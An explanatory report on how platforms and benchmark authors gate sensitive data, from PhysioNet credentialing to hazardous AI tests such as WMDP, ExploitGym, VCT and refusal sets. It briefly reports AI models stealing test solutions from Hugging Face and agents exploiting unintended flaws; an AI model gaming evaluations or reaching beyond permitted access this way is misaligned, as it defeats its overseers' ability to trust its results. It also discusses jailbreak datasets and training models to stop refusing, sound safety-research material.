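1. Create an account and apply for credentialing, PhysioNet's term for its check on who applicants are and why they want the data.
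2. Give her supervisor's name and contact details as a reference, according to Georgia Tech's *April 16, 2026 BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon*, a set of instructions for students.
3. Complete a course on research with human data and upload the report.
4. Wait for staff to approve the credentialing application and the training report, which they review separately.
5. Sign the data use agreement for MIMIC.
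6. Download the files or use a copy in the cloud.

PhysioNet's credentialing review covers both identity and purpose. According to *What is credentialing?*, a member of PhysioNet's team reviews the application and verifies that the applicant has "a legitimate interest in the data". PhysioNet may also email the applicant's reference, who has to respond. That response is evidence from someone other than the applicant, which manual approval on Hugging Face does not require.

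PhysioNet can also confirm an applicant's training directly with the course provider, the CITI Program. PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions* tells applicants to register with CITI as affiliates of MIT, even if they have no other connection with MIT. This makes the course free and allows PhysioNet to check the record. One gated dataset on Hugging Face uses a similar method. Because the hub's form does not accept attachments, the dataset's form asks for the web address where CITI verifies the certificate. The certificate still does not prove that the applicant is the person it names.

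Reviewers can also find evidence in ORCID, a nonprofit registry that gives researchers a permanent identifier and a record of their work. PhysioNet's reviewers check who added each item to an applicant's record (ORCID, 2022). Researchers can add a job themselves, but a university can also add it through an authenticated connection. Reviewers can accept the job more quickly if the university added it, because the employer has then confirmed it.

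PhysioNet relies on references and institutions that already know the applicant. Its instructions do not ask for a passport or any other government identifier, although NIST requires one even at IAL1.

Downloading from PhysioNet works much as it does on Hugging Face. In November 2026, PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) announced a program that lets users log in through a browser or, for scheduled jobs, store an access token. The program can also list the steps a user still has to complete for a dataset, which should prevent some of the confusion that Hugging Face's error messages cause. MIMIC recommends using the data in the cloud but also allows local copies, so files can leave the platform.

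PhysioNet is clearer than Hugging Face about who an approval covers. Each person needs their own access, and PhysioNet forbids sharing credentialed data within a team or class. The *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0* also requires users to promise not to share their access with anyone else. These rules would forbid the student's colleagues from relying on her token.

### Synapse, Redivis and secure environments

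Synapse is a platform for sharing biomedical data, run by the nonprofit Sage Bionetworks. It has traditionally let users validate their profiles and had an access team review requests for some controlled data. Current requirements may differ, and individual datasets can add their own.

PhysioNet hosts measurements calculated from the voice recordings in the Bridge2AI-Voice dataset, while the raw audio is available through Synapse. PhysioNet describes access to the audio as "a more involved process" that requires institutional sign-off, and directs applicants to the dataset's access committee. An institution that signs off has some responsibility for what its researcher does, unlike a person who gives a reference.

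A recording of someone's voice can identify them much more easily than a table of measurements can, so it makes sense to require stricter checks for access to the audio. Researchers who need only the measurements avoid the extra checks.

Redivis, a platform where organisations share research data, can attach approval to a project. Redivis' *Data access* distinguishes requirements that each researcher completes from requirements that apply once to the whole project. Each researcher might have to complete training, for example, whereas an ethics committee's approval of a research plan applies to the whole project. Administrators of the organisation that controls the data decide whether the researchers have met the requirements.

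If access requires an approved project, all analysis of the data must take place inside one. Someone working outside an approved project may still see the contents of an existing analysis, but cannot run queries or code until the organisation's administrators approve the project or the work moves to an approved one. Applying also lets the administrators see the project, so they have some chance of noticing if the work no longer matches the application.

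If the student wanted to use the pathogen questions for a second purpose, a project rule should require a new approval, whereas Hugging Face would not check again. The rule is weaker if people can export the data, and requiring them to analyse it in one place does not by itself prevent that, so the group would also need to check the export settings.

The *Data Access Application Guide* for SOMAR, an archive of social-media data at the University of Michigan, lists ethics review documents, a signed agreement and a CV among the parts of a full application. Approved researchers can use the archive's most sensitive datasets, including those from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, only in a secure virtual environment.

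### The platforms compared

The table shows the usual process on each platform, although uploaders and organisations can often add requirements.

| Platform | What the requester does | Who decides | Main evidence | How users get the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs in and submits a form | The uploader, or the hub under automatic approval | An account, an email address and typed answers | Download |
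| Zenodo | Submits a form, sometimes without an account | The uploader | Typed answers | Download |
| Harvard Dataverse | Requests a restricted file and may fill in a guestbook | The dataset's authors | Typed answers, and sometimes a signed agreement | Download |
| PhysioNet, credentialed data | Applies for credentialing, takes a course and signs an agreement | PhysioNet's staff | A reference, a training report and institutional records | Download or cloud access |
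| Synapse, Bridge2AI recordings | Contacts the access committee and gets institutional sign-off | The access committee | The institution's approval | Through Synapse |
| Redivis, project-based access | Meets the requirements for the researchers and the project | The data organisation's administrators | Set by the organisation, for example an ethics approval | Analysis inside the approved project |

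Hugging Face, Zenodo and Harvard Dataverse supply the request form and leave the checking to whoever shared the data. The biggest difference is at PhysioNet, where staff apply one process to everyone who wants credentialed data. Researchers who see that a dataset requires credentialing therefore know roughly what checks its users have been through.

### What stricter checks cost

ORCID reported in 2022 that PhysioNet's staff typically reviewed about 350 applications a week. If each took the fifteen minutes assumed earlier for a request on Hugging Face, the reviews would take about 88 hours a week, more than two full-time jobs. A review could take much less time if the applicant has a good ORCID record, or more if their references do not answer.

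PhysioNet says approval typically takes one to two weeks, but it has repeatedly fallen behind. In December, PhysioNet (2020) announced that it would stop taking new applications until 4 January to clear a backlog. In April 2022, PhysioNet (2022) warned of delays of up to 45 days because of a high volume of applications. At 350 reviews a week, a 45-day wait implies a queue of about 2,250 people. This year, PhysioNet's *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) warned of significant delays because of staffing changes.

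PhysioNet does not offer faster reviews to people with deadlines. An application can also stall because a reference is on holiday or the email went to a spam folder, and PhysioNet advises applicants who have waited more than a week to ask their reference to look for its message. But PhysioNet publishes a typical review time and announces delays, while the master's student waiting for an uploader on Hugging Face had no estimate and no notice of a delay.

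None of these platforms seems to publish an approval rate, so outsiders cannot estimate how many honest researchers the stricter checks turn away.

Stricter checks also make access harder for people without an institution. PhysioNet recommends an institutional email address to avoid delays, but does not strictly require one. Independent researchers who lack one may also have no supervisor and an almost empty ORCID record. A process that asks for institutional sign-off is even harder for them, because they have nobody who can sign. The checks favour established researchers, because people with long publication records are the easiest to verify.

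Some platforms exclude people because of where they live or work. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) says that US rules led the platform to block certain datasets for users with IP addresses or affiliations in six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The US National Institutes of Health's *Implementation Update* barred institutions in those countries from the agency's controlled-access repositories starting in April 2025.

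PhysioNet's rule covers users' affiliations as well as where they connect from, so it would stop an employee of a Hong Kong university who was visiting Boston. A location check like Hugging Face's would miss that person. PhysioNet tells users that the restrictions are "not a judgment on your work as researchers", and they provide no evidence of anyone's intentions.

### How well health-data checks suit hazardous tests

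The university group could use much of PhysioNet's process for its fifty pathogen questions, including the independent reference, the separate approval for each person, and the promises to keep the data secure and not share access. But PhysioNet designed the process to protect patients, and a hazardous test can do harm in a different way.

The training is the clearest mismatch because the course covers research with human data and privacy. It should teach people why they must not try to identify a patient, but it may teach them nothing about handling information that could help someone misuse a pathogen. The group would need a different course. Training is also better at preventing mistakes than deliberate misuse, since a person with bad intentions can pass a test on the rules.

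Ethics approval has a similar problem. A committee that reviews research on people may have nothing to review if a project consists of asking an AI model questions. The student could truthfully say she did not need its approval, and the group would have no evidence about her purpose. A university's biosafety committee would be a more natural choice because its members know about dangerous organisms, though they may know little about AI evaluation.

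Credentials are also harder to interpret. For hospital records, a research background is reassuring because it suggests that the applicant has a real use for the data and a career to lose. For pathogen questions, it suggests the same things, but the applicant may also have the skills to act on what they read. Someone without laboratory training would seem a weaker candidate but might be less able to cause harm.

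An expert probably has little to gain from a test of textbook knowledge, because they already know most of the answers. This is less likely to be true if the questions combine details from several specialities, since an expert in one may not know the others. The group should therefore treat credentials as evidence that an applicant is accountable, and judge separately what that applicant could learn from the test.

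Secure environments are also an imperfect fit. Preventing copying protects patients because thousands of records are difficult to memorise. Fifty short questions are much easier to remember, so anyone who reads them can write them down later. A secure environment would still help prevent accidental leaks and automated copying.

Researchers may not need to read an evaluation set to use it, which is an advantage over patient data. The group could run the student's model on the pathogen questions itself and send back only the scores, without showing her any dangerous material. The group would need access to her model and somebody to run the test. She could not check the questions for mistakes, so this would suit people who want a score better than people who want to study the test.

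Evaluating a model that runs on a company's servers creates another difficulty, because the researcher has to send the company the questions. PhysioNet's agreement prohibits sharing access to credentialed data with third parties, including by sending it through an online service. Its guidance strongly recommends running language models locally. People who use an outside service must verify that it does not retain the data, train on it or let humans review it, and PhysioNet says it cannot check the services itself.

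That rule would be worth copying for the pathogen questions because it would help keep them away from strangers and out of training data. The student could easily follow it when testing her own laboratory's model, but this would be much harder when comparing that model with a commercial one. If she could not confirm how a company handled her questions, she would have to leave its model out, even though other people may most want to know about the safety of widely used commercial models.

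The group's biggest practical problem is scale. PhysioNet credentials a researcher once, and that person can then sign agreements for different datasets without repeating the whole process. A group with fifty questions would have to build a process, find reviewers and contact references for a single small file. It would make more sense for several groups with hazardous tests to share one credentialing service, with its own training and reviewers who understand the hazards. They could build it on PhysioNet's software, which is open source and which the University of Toronto was already using for a medical AI project in 2022.

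## Gated evaluation sets on biology, chemistry and cyberattack

Researchers who publish hazardous tests have no shared service for checking applicants' credentials, so they manage the risk mainly by choosing what to release. The questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, are public, but access to a collection of biology papers is restricted. CyberGym and ExploitGym, two tests of hacking ability, have public tasks but no full set of public solutions. Access to any of the files in PostExploitBench, another hacking test, requires manual approval. The Virology Capabilities Test is not on an open hub.

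### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, released it in March 2024 with a consortium of experts. The original version had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*. The current version has 3,668, of which 1,987 are about cybersecurity, 1,273 about biology and 408 about chemistry.

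Anyone can download the WMDP questions and answers without applying. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the conference paper by Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues, explains that they are public because governments and AI companies were keeping their own tests for hazardous knowledge private, and those tests covered few kinds of misuse. This limited other researchers' work on making models safer.

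The developers reduced the risk by asking about closely related subjects and the background to dangerous knowledge while avoiding the most dangerous details, which is why the name includes the word "proxy". Experts also checked the questions before release and removed those they considered too sensitive.

The developers later removed more questions, this time for reasons other than safety. According to release notes copied on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, in April 2024 they dropped some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential", meaning the questions were too harmless to belong in the test, and some cybersecurity questions because they were too long. The current version has 489 fewer questions than the original, but a slightly higher proportion of its biology questions may be hazardous.

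Because the dataset had no gate, the developers had no list of users to email about these corrections, so they posted a notice asking everyone to download the questions again. A researcher who missed the notice would have kept using the old version, and their scores would not have been comparable with other people's.

WMDP also comes with text for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping its other abilities. The developers' method, first called CUT and later RMU, uses two collections of text. Training pushes the model's internal activity towards random values on the "forget" collection and keeps it close to what it was before on the "retain" collection.

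For biology, the forget collection consists of research papers that the developers used in writing the questions. They have shared it only on request, while leaving the others open. The restriction makes sense because someone could use the papers to teach a model the material instead of removing it. The papers were already published, so the restriction mainly protects the selection. Without the selection, a person would have to work out which of the millions of biology papers matter.

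Hugging Face's download counter for the openly released questions stood at about 31,500 in August 2026, as shown on the page for OPTML-Group's model *SimNPO-WMDP-llama3-8b*. That model also came out of the open release, since OPTML-Group, another research group, made it to try out a different unlearning method.

### PostExploitBench

OpenCyberRange's *PostExploitBench* tests AI agents on post-exploitation, which is what attackers do after they break into a first computer, such as moving to others on the same network. The tests take place in isolated, simulated networks. The dataset, which was on Hugging Face by June 2026, includes deliberately vulnerable services, descriptions of the challenges and files for checking whether an agent succeeded.

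OpenCyberRange reviews access requests manually and asks applicants to use an institutional or organisational email address. Hugging Face also gives OpenCyberRange each applicant's username. The notice shown before login includes no question about why applicants want the files, but any extra questions would appear only after login. OpenCyberRange grants access only to individual accounts, as do all gated repositories on Hugging Face.

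The terms are much more detailed than the request for information. Applicants must agree not to do any of the following:

- train or fine-tune a model on the material;
- build another dataset or a searchable collection from it;
- use it to improve an agent;
- redistribute the files;
- expose the vulnerable services to the public internet;
- attack other people's systems.

The restrictions on training and improvement also cover solutions, metadata and records of what an agent did during a test. If a company runs the test, sees its agent get stuck on a step and fixes the problem, it has arguably broken the ban on "agent optimization", even if it sells the agent to defenders.

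The access notice bans any "capability improvement", while the card bans only "offensive capability improvement". A team that wants to make a model better at detecting intruders would not know which rule applies. The university group should use the same wording in both places, because applicants will otherwise follow whichever version suits them.

The rule about the public internet is more useful. A student who installs a vulnerable service on an ordinary server could accidentally let in a real attacker. Students who know the rule have every reason to follow it, so it can work even if nobody checks.

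PostExploitBench had five downloads in the month before its page was saved in June 2026. At fifteen minutes per request, one person could review that many applicants in 75 minutes. Even if WMDP's 31,500 downloads came from only 315 people, reviewing their applications would take about 79 hours.

The two numbers do not measure how much the gate discourages people, because WMDP is older and better known, many more researchers can use a multiple-choice test than a simulated network, and automated jobs can inflate either number.

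### CyberGym and ExploitGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. It has 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. The benchmark's developers released the tasks openly on Hugging Face in 2025 to "encourage transparency and reproducibility".

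In the standard task, an agent receives a program's unpatched source code and a short description of the flaw. It must produce an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. Researchers can make the task harder by leaving out the description, or easier by adding a crash report or the patch. An earlier version of the CyberGym paper lists the files that agents receive at each difficulty level, and the known crashing input is not among them.

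*ExploitGym*, a May 2026 paper by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, describes 898 tasks that start where CyberGym's stop. The agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must develop a working attack. The tasks cover ordinary programs (520), the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript (185), and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (193). Huang (2026), in *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam*, reports that the public version 1.0 contains 869 of these tasks and that its code has an Apache 2.0 licence.

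To pass, the agent must retrieve a secret value that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. The test generates this value automatically, so there is no fixed answer to memorise. A second AI agent then checks that the attack used the intended flaw, because agents often find an easier one.

The developers divided their material like this:

| Material | CyberGym | ExploitGym |
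|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code and description | Open | Open |
| Input that triggers the flaw | Not among the files given to agents | Open |
| Patch | Open, but used only at the easiest level | Included, but hidden from agents by default |
| Working attack | Not part of the test | No solution for every task |
| Flaws that agents discover during testing | Held back until patched, or for 90 days | Held back until patched, or for 90 days |

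OpenAI's models stole solutions to both tests from Hugging Face in July 2026, so some solutions did exist outside the open files. But many ExploitGym tasks had no known solution to withhold. Wang, Schiller and colleagues say they don't have a proven attack for every task because exploitation is so difficult. Some of the flaws may not be exploitable at all.

For some tasks, the complete attacks came from Google's kernelCTF programme, which collects attacks on the Linux kernel. The developers, with help from AI agents, cut each one down to a minimal input that triggers the flaw and removed the details of the attack from the description. This makes the test fairer, because agents have to work out the attack themselves. But it does little to keep the attacks from anyone who looks for them, because the originals came from a public repository.

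### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether an AI model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues announced it in April 2025. Its 322 questions combine text with images and draw on the knowledge of dozens of expert virologists.

The developers published their results but did not put the question set on an open hub. Organisations that want to use it must ask the developers directly. The test therefore has no public access form or download counter, and outsiders cannot see what applicants must provide.

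The developers describe expert help with virology experiments as inherently dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial research and misuse. Keeping the questions private also makes them less likely to end up in training data.

The human scores are another reason for caution, because they suggest that many experts would learn something from VCT's answers. Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of only 22.1% of questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, which was publicly available at the time, scored 43.8%.

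### The releases compared

| Material | Size | First available | Access | Information requested | Developers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions | 3,668 questions (originally 4,157) | March 2024 | Open | None | Other tests were private and narrow |
| WMDP biology papers | A selection of published research | 2024 | On request | An application to the developers | Risk of misuse |
| PostExploitBench | No number of challenges given | By June 2026 | Gated, with manual approval | Username and institutional email address | Controlled, reproducible evaluation |
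| CyberGym tasks | 1,507 tasks | 2025 | Open | None | Transparency and reproducibility |
| ExploitGym tasks | 898 tasks, 869 in version 1.0 | 2026 | Open | None | Rigorous testing under realistic conditions |
| VCT questions | 322 questions | Results published April 2025 | By arrangement with the developers | No public form | Dual-use knowledge |

The restrictions only loosely match how hazardous the datasets appear. PostExploitBench and ExploitGym both contain vulnerable software for AI agents to attack, but only PostExploitBench is gated. Its vulnerable services run in purpose-built networks, while ExploitGym uses flaws that affected widely used software, including the Linux kernel. Judging by their public descriptions, ExploitGym seems at least as useful to an attacker as PostExploitBench.

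Even the two open hacking tests follow different safety rules. CyberGym includes only flaws that developers had patched at least three months earlier. ExploitGym also includes only flaws already patched, but with no minimum wait, even though its tasks take an agent closer to a real attack.

### Which part carries the risk

Publishing WMDP's answer key with its questions adds little risk. Each answer is one of four options that the reader can already see, and GPT-4 could answer about four fifths of the biology questions when the test came out. The biology papers are a bigger concern because they explain the subject at length and can serve as training data, so the Center for AI Safety seems to have been right to restrict them.

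VCT is harder to divide because a question about a failed experiment has to describe the experiment, and its answer explains how to make it work. Removing the answers would help, but a skilled reader might still learn something from which problems the developers chose. The developers could publish a few harmless examples to show what the test is like, but publishing most of it would reveal its useful details.

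In the hacking tests, working attacks carry the most obvious risk, and running ExploitGym produces many of them. In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Across that experiment and some longer runs, the agents produced attacks for 239 tasks. A researcher who downloads a harmless-looking task could therefore have a much more dangerous working attack within a day, and a gate on the original dataset would not cover it.

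Most of these attacks would fail against an ordinary, well-maintained computer. The developers turned off standard defences for the main experiment, in which seven models succeeded 369 times in total. When they reran those tasks with the defences on, the models succeeded 69 times. That is still enough to justify handling the results more carefully than the tasks.

The test environment is another source of risk. Each ExploitGym task includes a target and an automatic check of whether an attack worked. A developer could use the same setup to train a model through reinforcement learning, letting it try thousands of attacks and rewarding the successful ones. ExploitGym's Apache 2.0 licence allows its code to be used this way, while OpenCyberRange explicitly forbids using PostExploitBench for reinforcement learning.

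OpenCyberRange has no obvious way to detect violations of its ban. The ban may still help, because large-scale training takes computing power that a lone attacker is unlikely to have. Most organisations with that much computing power are companies with legal and reputational reasons to comply.

### How much was already public

The CyberGym test takes 1,368 of its 1,507 tasks from ARVO, an earlier public collection of reproducible software flaws from OSS-Fuzz. Gating those tasks would have inconvenienced researchers while leaving attackers free to use ARVO.

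Wang, Schiller and colleagues likewise say that ExploitGym's data comes from public code repositories and lists of flaws. This is largely true, but the public entries for some flaws had no input that would trigger them, so the developers used Claude Opus 4.6 to create one and checked it by hand. For Chrome, Google keeps the inputs found by its automatic testing private, so the developers recovered inputs from tests that programmers had published alongside the patches.

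A capable attacker could have done the same work, but it takes time. According to the CyberGym paper, security experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. At that rate, reproducing all 898 ExploitGym flaws would take about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. ExploitGym saves an attacker less time than that because many of the flaws already had public inputs, and because an AI agent can now do much of the work, as the developers' use of Claude shows.

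A patched flaw can still do harm, because some people install updates months late and some devices never get them. CyberGym's developers note that attackers routinely study patches to find ways into systems that have not installed them, and the benchmark's easiest level deliberately imitates this by showing the agent the patch. The developers still conclude that the dataset poses no immediate risk to software, since every flaw has had a patch for at least three months. That conclusion is reasonable if it means that the dataset adds little to what attackers could learn from the patches, but it would be too strong as a claim that nobody still runs the vulnerable versions.

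WMDP's biology questions and papers rest largely on published science, so an attacker with enough time could assemble something similar. VCT, by contrast, covers practical knowledge that experienced laboratory workers often have but papers leave out. Experts with internet access missed most of its questions, so the answers are probably hard to find online.

### Splitting a release by time

Security researchers customarily wait until a flaw is fixed before publishing dangerous information about it. CyberGym's developers followed this practice for the 34 previously unknown flaws that agents found during the research. They reported each flaw to the software's maintainers and withheld the input that triggers it until a patch was available or 90 days had passed.

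If the developers reported a flaw on 1 March and the maintainers patched it on 10 April, the developers could publish from 10 April. Without a patch, they could publish on 30 May. The deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry, but information about an unpatched flaw can become public. When the CyberGym paper came out, maintainers had patched ten of the 34 flaws.

This method does not work for the university group's pathogen questions. The human body can't be patched like software, and a vaccine may take years or never arrive, so there is no set date after which a dangerous answer becomes safe. The group can divide its questions by subject or level of detail, but it should assume that anything it publishes will remain as sensitive as it was on release.

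Some material can even become more dangerous over time, because AI models improve. In May 2026, the best model in the ExploitGym paper solved 17% of the tasks. By July, according to Huang, GPT-5.6 Sol was solving about 34%. Turning a crashing input into an attack took considerable skill in 2024, but as models improve, an open task of this kind becomes useful to people with less skill. Developers should therefore review their access decisions from time to time.

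### What approval rests on

WMDP's questions and both open hacking tests require no approval. PostExploitBench is the only one of the four hub releases for which a person reviews each request, and the only evidence its notice lists is an institutional email address. OpenCyberRange does not describe its criteria, so it is unclear whether its reviewers look into an applicant's work or only check the email domain.

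The notice includes a request for an institutional address but no statement that one is compulsory. Refusing personal addresses would be a particular problem for a hacking test, because many capable security researchers work independently.

VCT's developers can learn more because they deal with each organisation directly. They can ask who will see the questions, agree on terms in writing and speak to the people running the test. This is manageable when most users are AI companies and government institutes. But it depends on personal judgement, and an unknown researcher could struggle to get a reply, as many people did when they requested the data behind medical papers.

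The strictest approval in the ExploitGym study was for access to the AI models. To measure what the models could do without safety filters, the researchers used OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relax the filters for approved security research. When they turned OpenAI's ordinary filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no attacks, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools.

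This arrangement fits the hazard quite well. Anyone can read the tasks, but only approved researchers can run the strongest models on them. Controlling access to the models also covers targets outside the test, whereas gating ExploitGym would not stop someone from giving a model a flaw from elsewhere.

The protection is weaker for open models, which people can run on their own computers without any company's filter. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 solved only four ExploitGym tasks in the May study and refused to continue on 23. Its successor, GLM-5.2, is an open model, and later open models will presumably be better at hacking. Someone who trains an open model to stop refusing would face no review.

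### The case for openness

The developers' main argument is that researchers cannot reduce a danger they cannot measure. WMDP gives some support for this. Outsiders used it to develop new unlearning methods, which they could test on the same questions as everyone else. Timothée Chauvin, an outside researcher, also reported a problem with the order of the answer options, and the developers fixed it within days of the release.

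Open tests also make it easier to compare models from rival companies. According to the CyberGym paper, the developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have all reported results on the benchmark. Kimi and GLM come from Chinese companies, which might have struggled to pass an American reviewer's checks if access had been gated. Safety researchers in every country benefit from knowing how well those models can hack.

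For hacking in particular, defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) explains that defenders use working attacks to judge how serious a flaw is, test their defences and develop patches. A maintainer with two hundred unfixed bugs would benefit greatly from a tool that could identify the ten an attacker could exploit. Researchers cannot build such a tool without realistic examples.

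When a company reports its model's score on VCT, outsiders cannot rerun the test, look for badly written questions or check whether the company prompted the model fairly. They have to trust the company and the test's developers. Both may deserve it, but a company that wants to show its model is safe has an interest in the result.

### The case for restriction

The argument for restriction is strongest when a mistake would be severe and permanent. If WMDP's developers had discovered in April 2024 that a question was too dangerous, they could have removed it from the hub but not from the thousands of computers that already had it. There might be no remedy for a leaked biology question, whereas a software maker can respond to a leaked attack by issuing a patch.

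Hazardous test sets can help people who lack expertise, because specialists have already chosen the important topics, removed errors and confirmed the answers. Someone who doesn't know which online explanations to believe could find a short list checked by experts more useful than a much larger body of material. Supporters of openness often reply that determined attackers can find the information anyway, which is a persuasive argument when the attacker is an expert with plenty of time.

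Restricting some tests also does less harm than the replication argument suggests. Developers can run the test themselves for researchers who want only a score, as the university group could for the student. A government institute or a rival university could hold a copy and audit it, which would address some of the worries about badly written questions. These arrangements take more work than uploading a file, and they suit a test with a few dozen users better than one with thousands.

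These arguments are stronger for some tests than for others. Openness seems right for CyberGym because the software flaws it uses all have patches and mostly came from a public collection. It also seems defensible for WMDP's questions because experts carefully considered what to leave out. ExploitGym is harder to judge because its developers created some new inputs and packaged everything in a form suitable for training. A three-month delay like CyberGym's would have inconvenienced researchers only slightly.

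For its fifty pathogen questions, the university group should follow VCT more closely than PostExploitBench. If the questions contain practical details that experts can't easily look up, an institutional email address is far too little evidence for giving someone access. If they resemble WMDP's, the group could ask outside specialists to remove the most dangerous ones and publish the rest. The reviewers should finish before the first upload, and they should be people who did not write the questions and have no paper that depends on the result.

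## Gated sets of harmful requests and test questions

Researchers also gate tests that contain little or no hazardous technical knowledge. Some are collections of harmful requests, which researchers send to a model to see whether it refuses. Others are difficult but harmless exam questions, which researchers gate to keep them out of training data.

### What the sets of harmful requests contain

SORRY-Bench (2025) has 440 requests that a model arguably should refuse, ten in each of 44 categories. The categories range from hate speech and help with crimes to advice that only a qualified professional should give. The researchers also reworded every request in 20 ways, for example by misspelling words or translating it, which added 8,800 more requests. Testers can therefore check whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in French.

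*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes WildGuardMix, a larger set of about 92,000 labelled examples for training and testing a filter that detects harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. The set also includes harmless requests, so that the filter learns not to block a programmer who asks how to "kill" a running program.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents, which can use tools as well as talk. It contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, with four versions of each task. One task tells the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport. The tools are imitations, so the search engine returns invented results and the email program sends nothing. The researchers also left out real people's names and addresses.

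| Dataset | Gate | What the user accepts | Review of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Planned in 2024 | Terms restricting use | The paper mentions none |
| SORRY-Bench | Click-through licence in April 2026 | A detailed licence | The dataset card mentions none |
| AgentHarm | None listed in May 2026 | No access form | None |

The WildGuardMix entry is the least certain because it rests on a plan from 2024, which is weak evidence of today's settings. The documentation for PyRIT, a tool for testing AI systems, supports the SORRY-Bench card because it describes an option to supply a Hugging Face token for gated access when loading the set. The AgentHarm entry comes from Weights & Biases' *Evaluation benchmark catalog*, which marks the tests that require access to a gated dataset. Uploaders can change these settings at any time, so it is worth checking a set's page before planning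 to use it.

SORRY-Bench's licence forbids passing the data to anyone else or using it to train models "for any harmful purpose". Users must not give the requests to models that generate images, audio or video. If the researchers ask, users must delete their copies and confirm the deletion in writing. The researchers can use the gate's contact list to send that request.

### Why a request is usually less dangerous than an answer

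A plain request such as "help me commit fraud" gives readers no new ability, since anyone who wants to commit fraud could write it themselves. A gate on a set of such requests mostly serves to warn people about offensive material and inform them of the rules. A correct answer to one of the university group's pathogen questions, however, could give a reader information they lacked.

This reasoning fails if the set also contains answers. In WildGuardMix's training data, 10,551 harmful requests come with both a refusal and an answer that complies. The complying answers make it easier to train a model to stop refusing than it would be with the requests alone, even though the models that wrote them were mostly small or old by today's standards and the answers may be wrong.

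Grading guidelines can cause a similar problem. GuidedBench, another gated set on Hugging Face, pairs each harmful question with guidelines on what a successful answer should contain. These make grading more consistent, but for a technical question they could amount to an outline of the answer. Applicants for GuidedBench are asked how they plan to use the data, a question that SORRY-Bench's licence does not include.

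The wording of a request can itself be dangerous. Many requests in WildGuardMix are jailbreaks, which are worded to bypass a model's safety training. Anyone who reads a jailbreak that still works can use it to get answers that this training was meant to prevent. A detailed request can also reveal information directly, since a question about the last step of a process may describe all the earlier ones.

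Publishing this material also helps defenders. Rao and colleagues needed a large collection of attacks to train their filter. When they put it in front of a model with little resistance to jailbreaks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, and the model refused only 0.4% of harmless requests. They had created the test attacks with the same method as some of the training data, so the filter may do less well against unfamiliar attacks.

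AgentHarm acknowledges that people could use its tasks to build more harmful agents. It uses imitation tools partly to limit this risk, because an agent that learns to use a fake email program has learned little about committing fraud in the real world. This precaution is built into the data, so it still works after someone copies the files.

### How contamination affects a refusal test

In a refusal test, contamination can make a model look safer than it is. A developer could train a model to refuse SORRY-Bench's exact requests, and the model would then score very well while still complying with slightly different harmful requests.

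SORRY-Bench's licence does little to stop developers from training on the test. It prohibits training for harmful purposes, but a developer could argue that teaching a model to refuse is beneficial. An uploader who wants trustworthy scores should forbid all training on the test, including safety training.

Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that memorising AgentHarm's public tasks would probably not help much with cheating, because the grading checks several steps of the agent's work. This is true for someone who wants to show that an agent can complete the tasks, but a developer who wants to show that an agent is safe only needs it to recognise each task and refuse, which is much easier.

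### Exam questions that researchers want to keep out of training data

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite spending over half an hour on average with full access to the web. Experts in the relevant field got 65%. The most widely used part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

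In October 2025, NVIDIA listed both GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam as gated datasets. In May 2026, Weights & Biases marked only Humanity's Last Exam, of the two, as gated. GPQA's gate may have changed in the meantime, or the two companies' tools may load the questions from different places.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions in dozens of subjects, including mathematics and the humanities. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) also kept a private set to check for overfitting, where a model does well on the published questions without having the wider ability those questions are supposed to measure.

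*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests AI assistants on tasks that are simple but tedious for people, such as finding a number on a website and using it in a calculation. It has 466 questions, and the answers to 300 of them were withheld.

GAIA's files were open at first. Then Microsoft's Bing search engine indexed the dataset's page and began to show some of the answers in search results. This was a serious problem because the test expects AI assistants to search the web. The leaked answers were to the questions that developers use for practice, because the researchers had never published the answers to the rest.

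GAIA's maintainers responded by adding a gate "to prevent bots from scraping the dataset", according to the dataset card. The form adds a single checkbox, in which users promise not to reshare the data outside a gated or private repository on the hub. Users do not have to give an employer or a purpose, because neither answer would help the maintainers stop crawlers and careless reposting.

### Promises not to repost

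nearai-bench, a repackaged version of GAIA's 165 practice questions, has its own gate. Its card says the copy must stay gated because of GAIA's terms, and it asks each new user to accept those terms.

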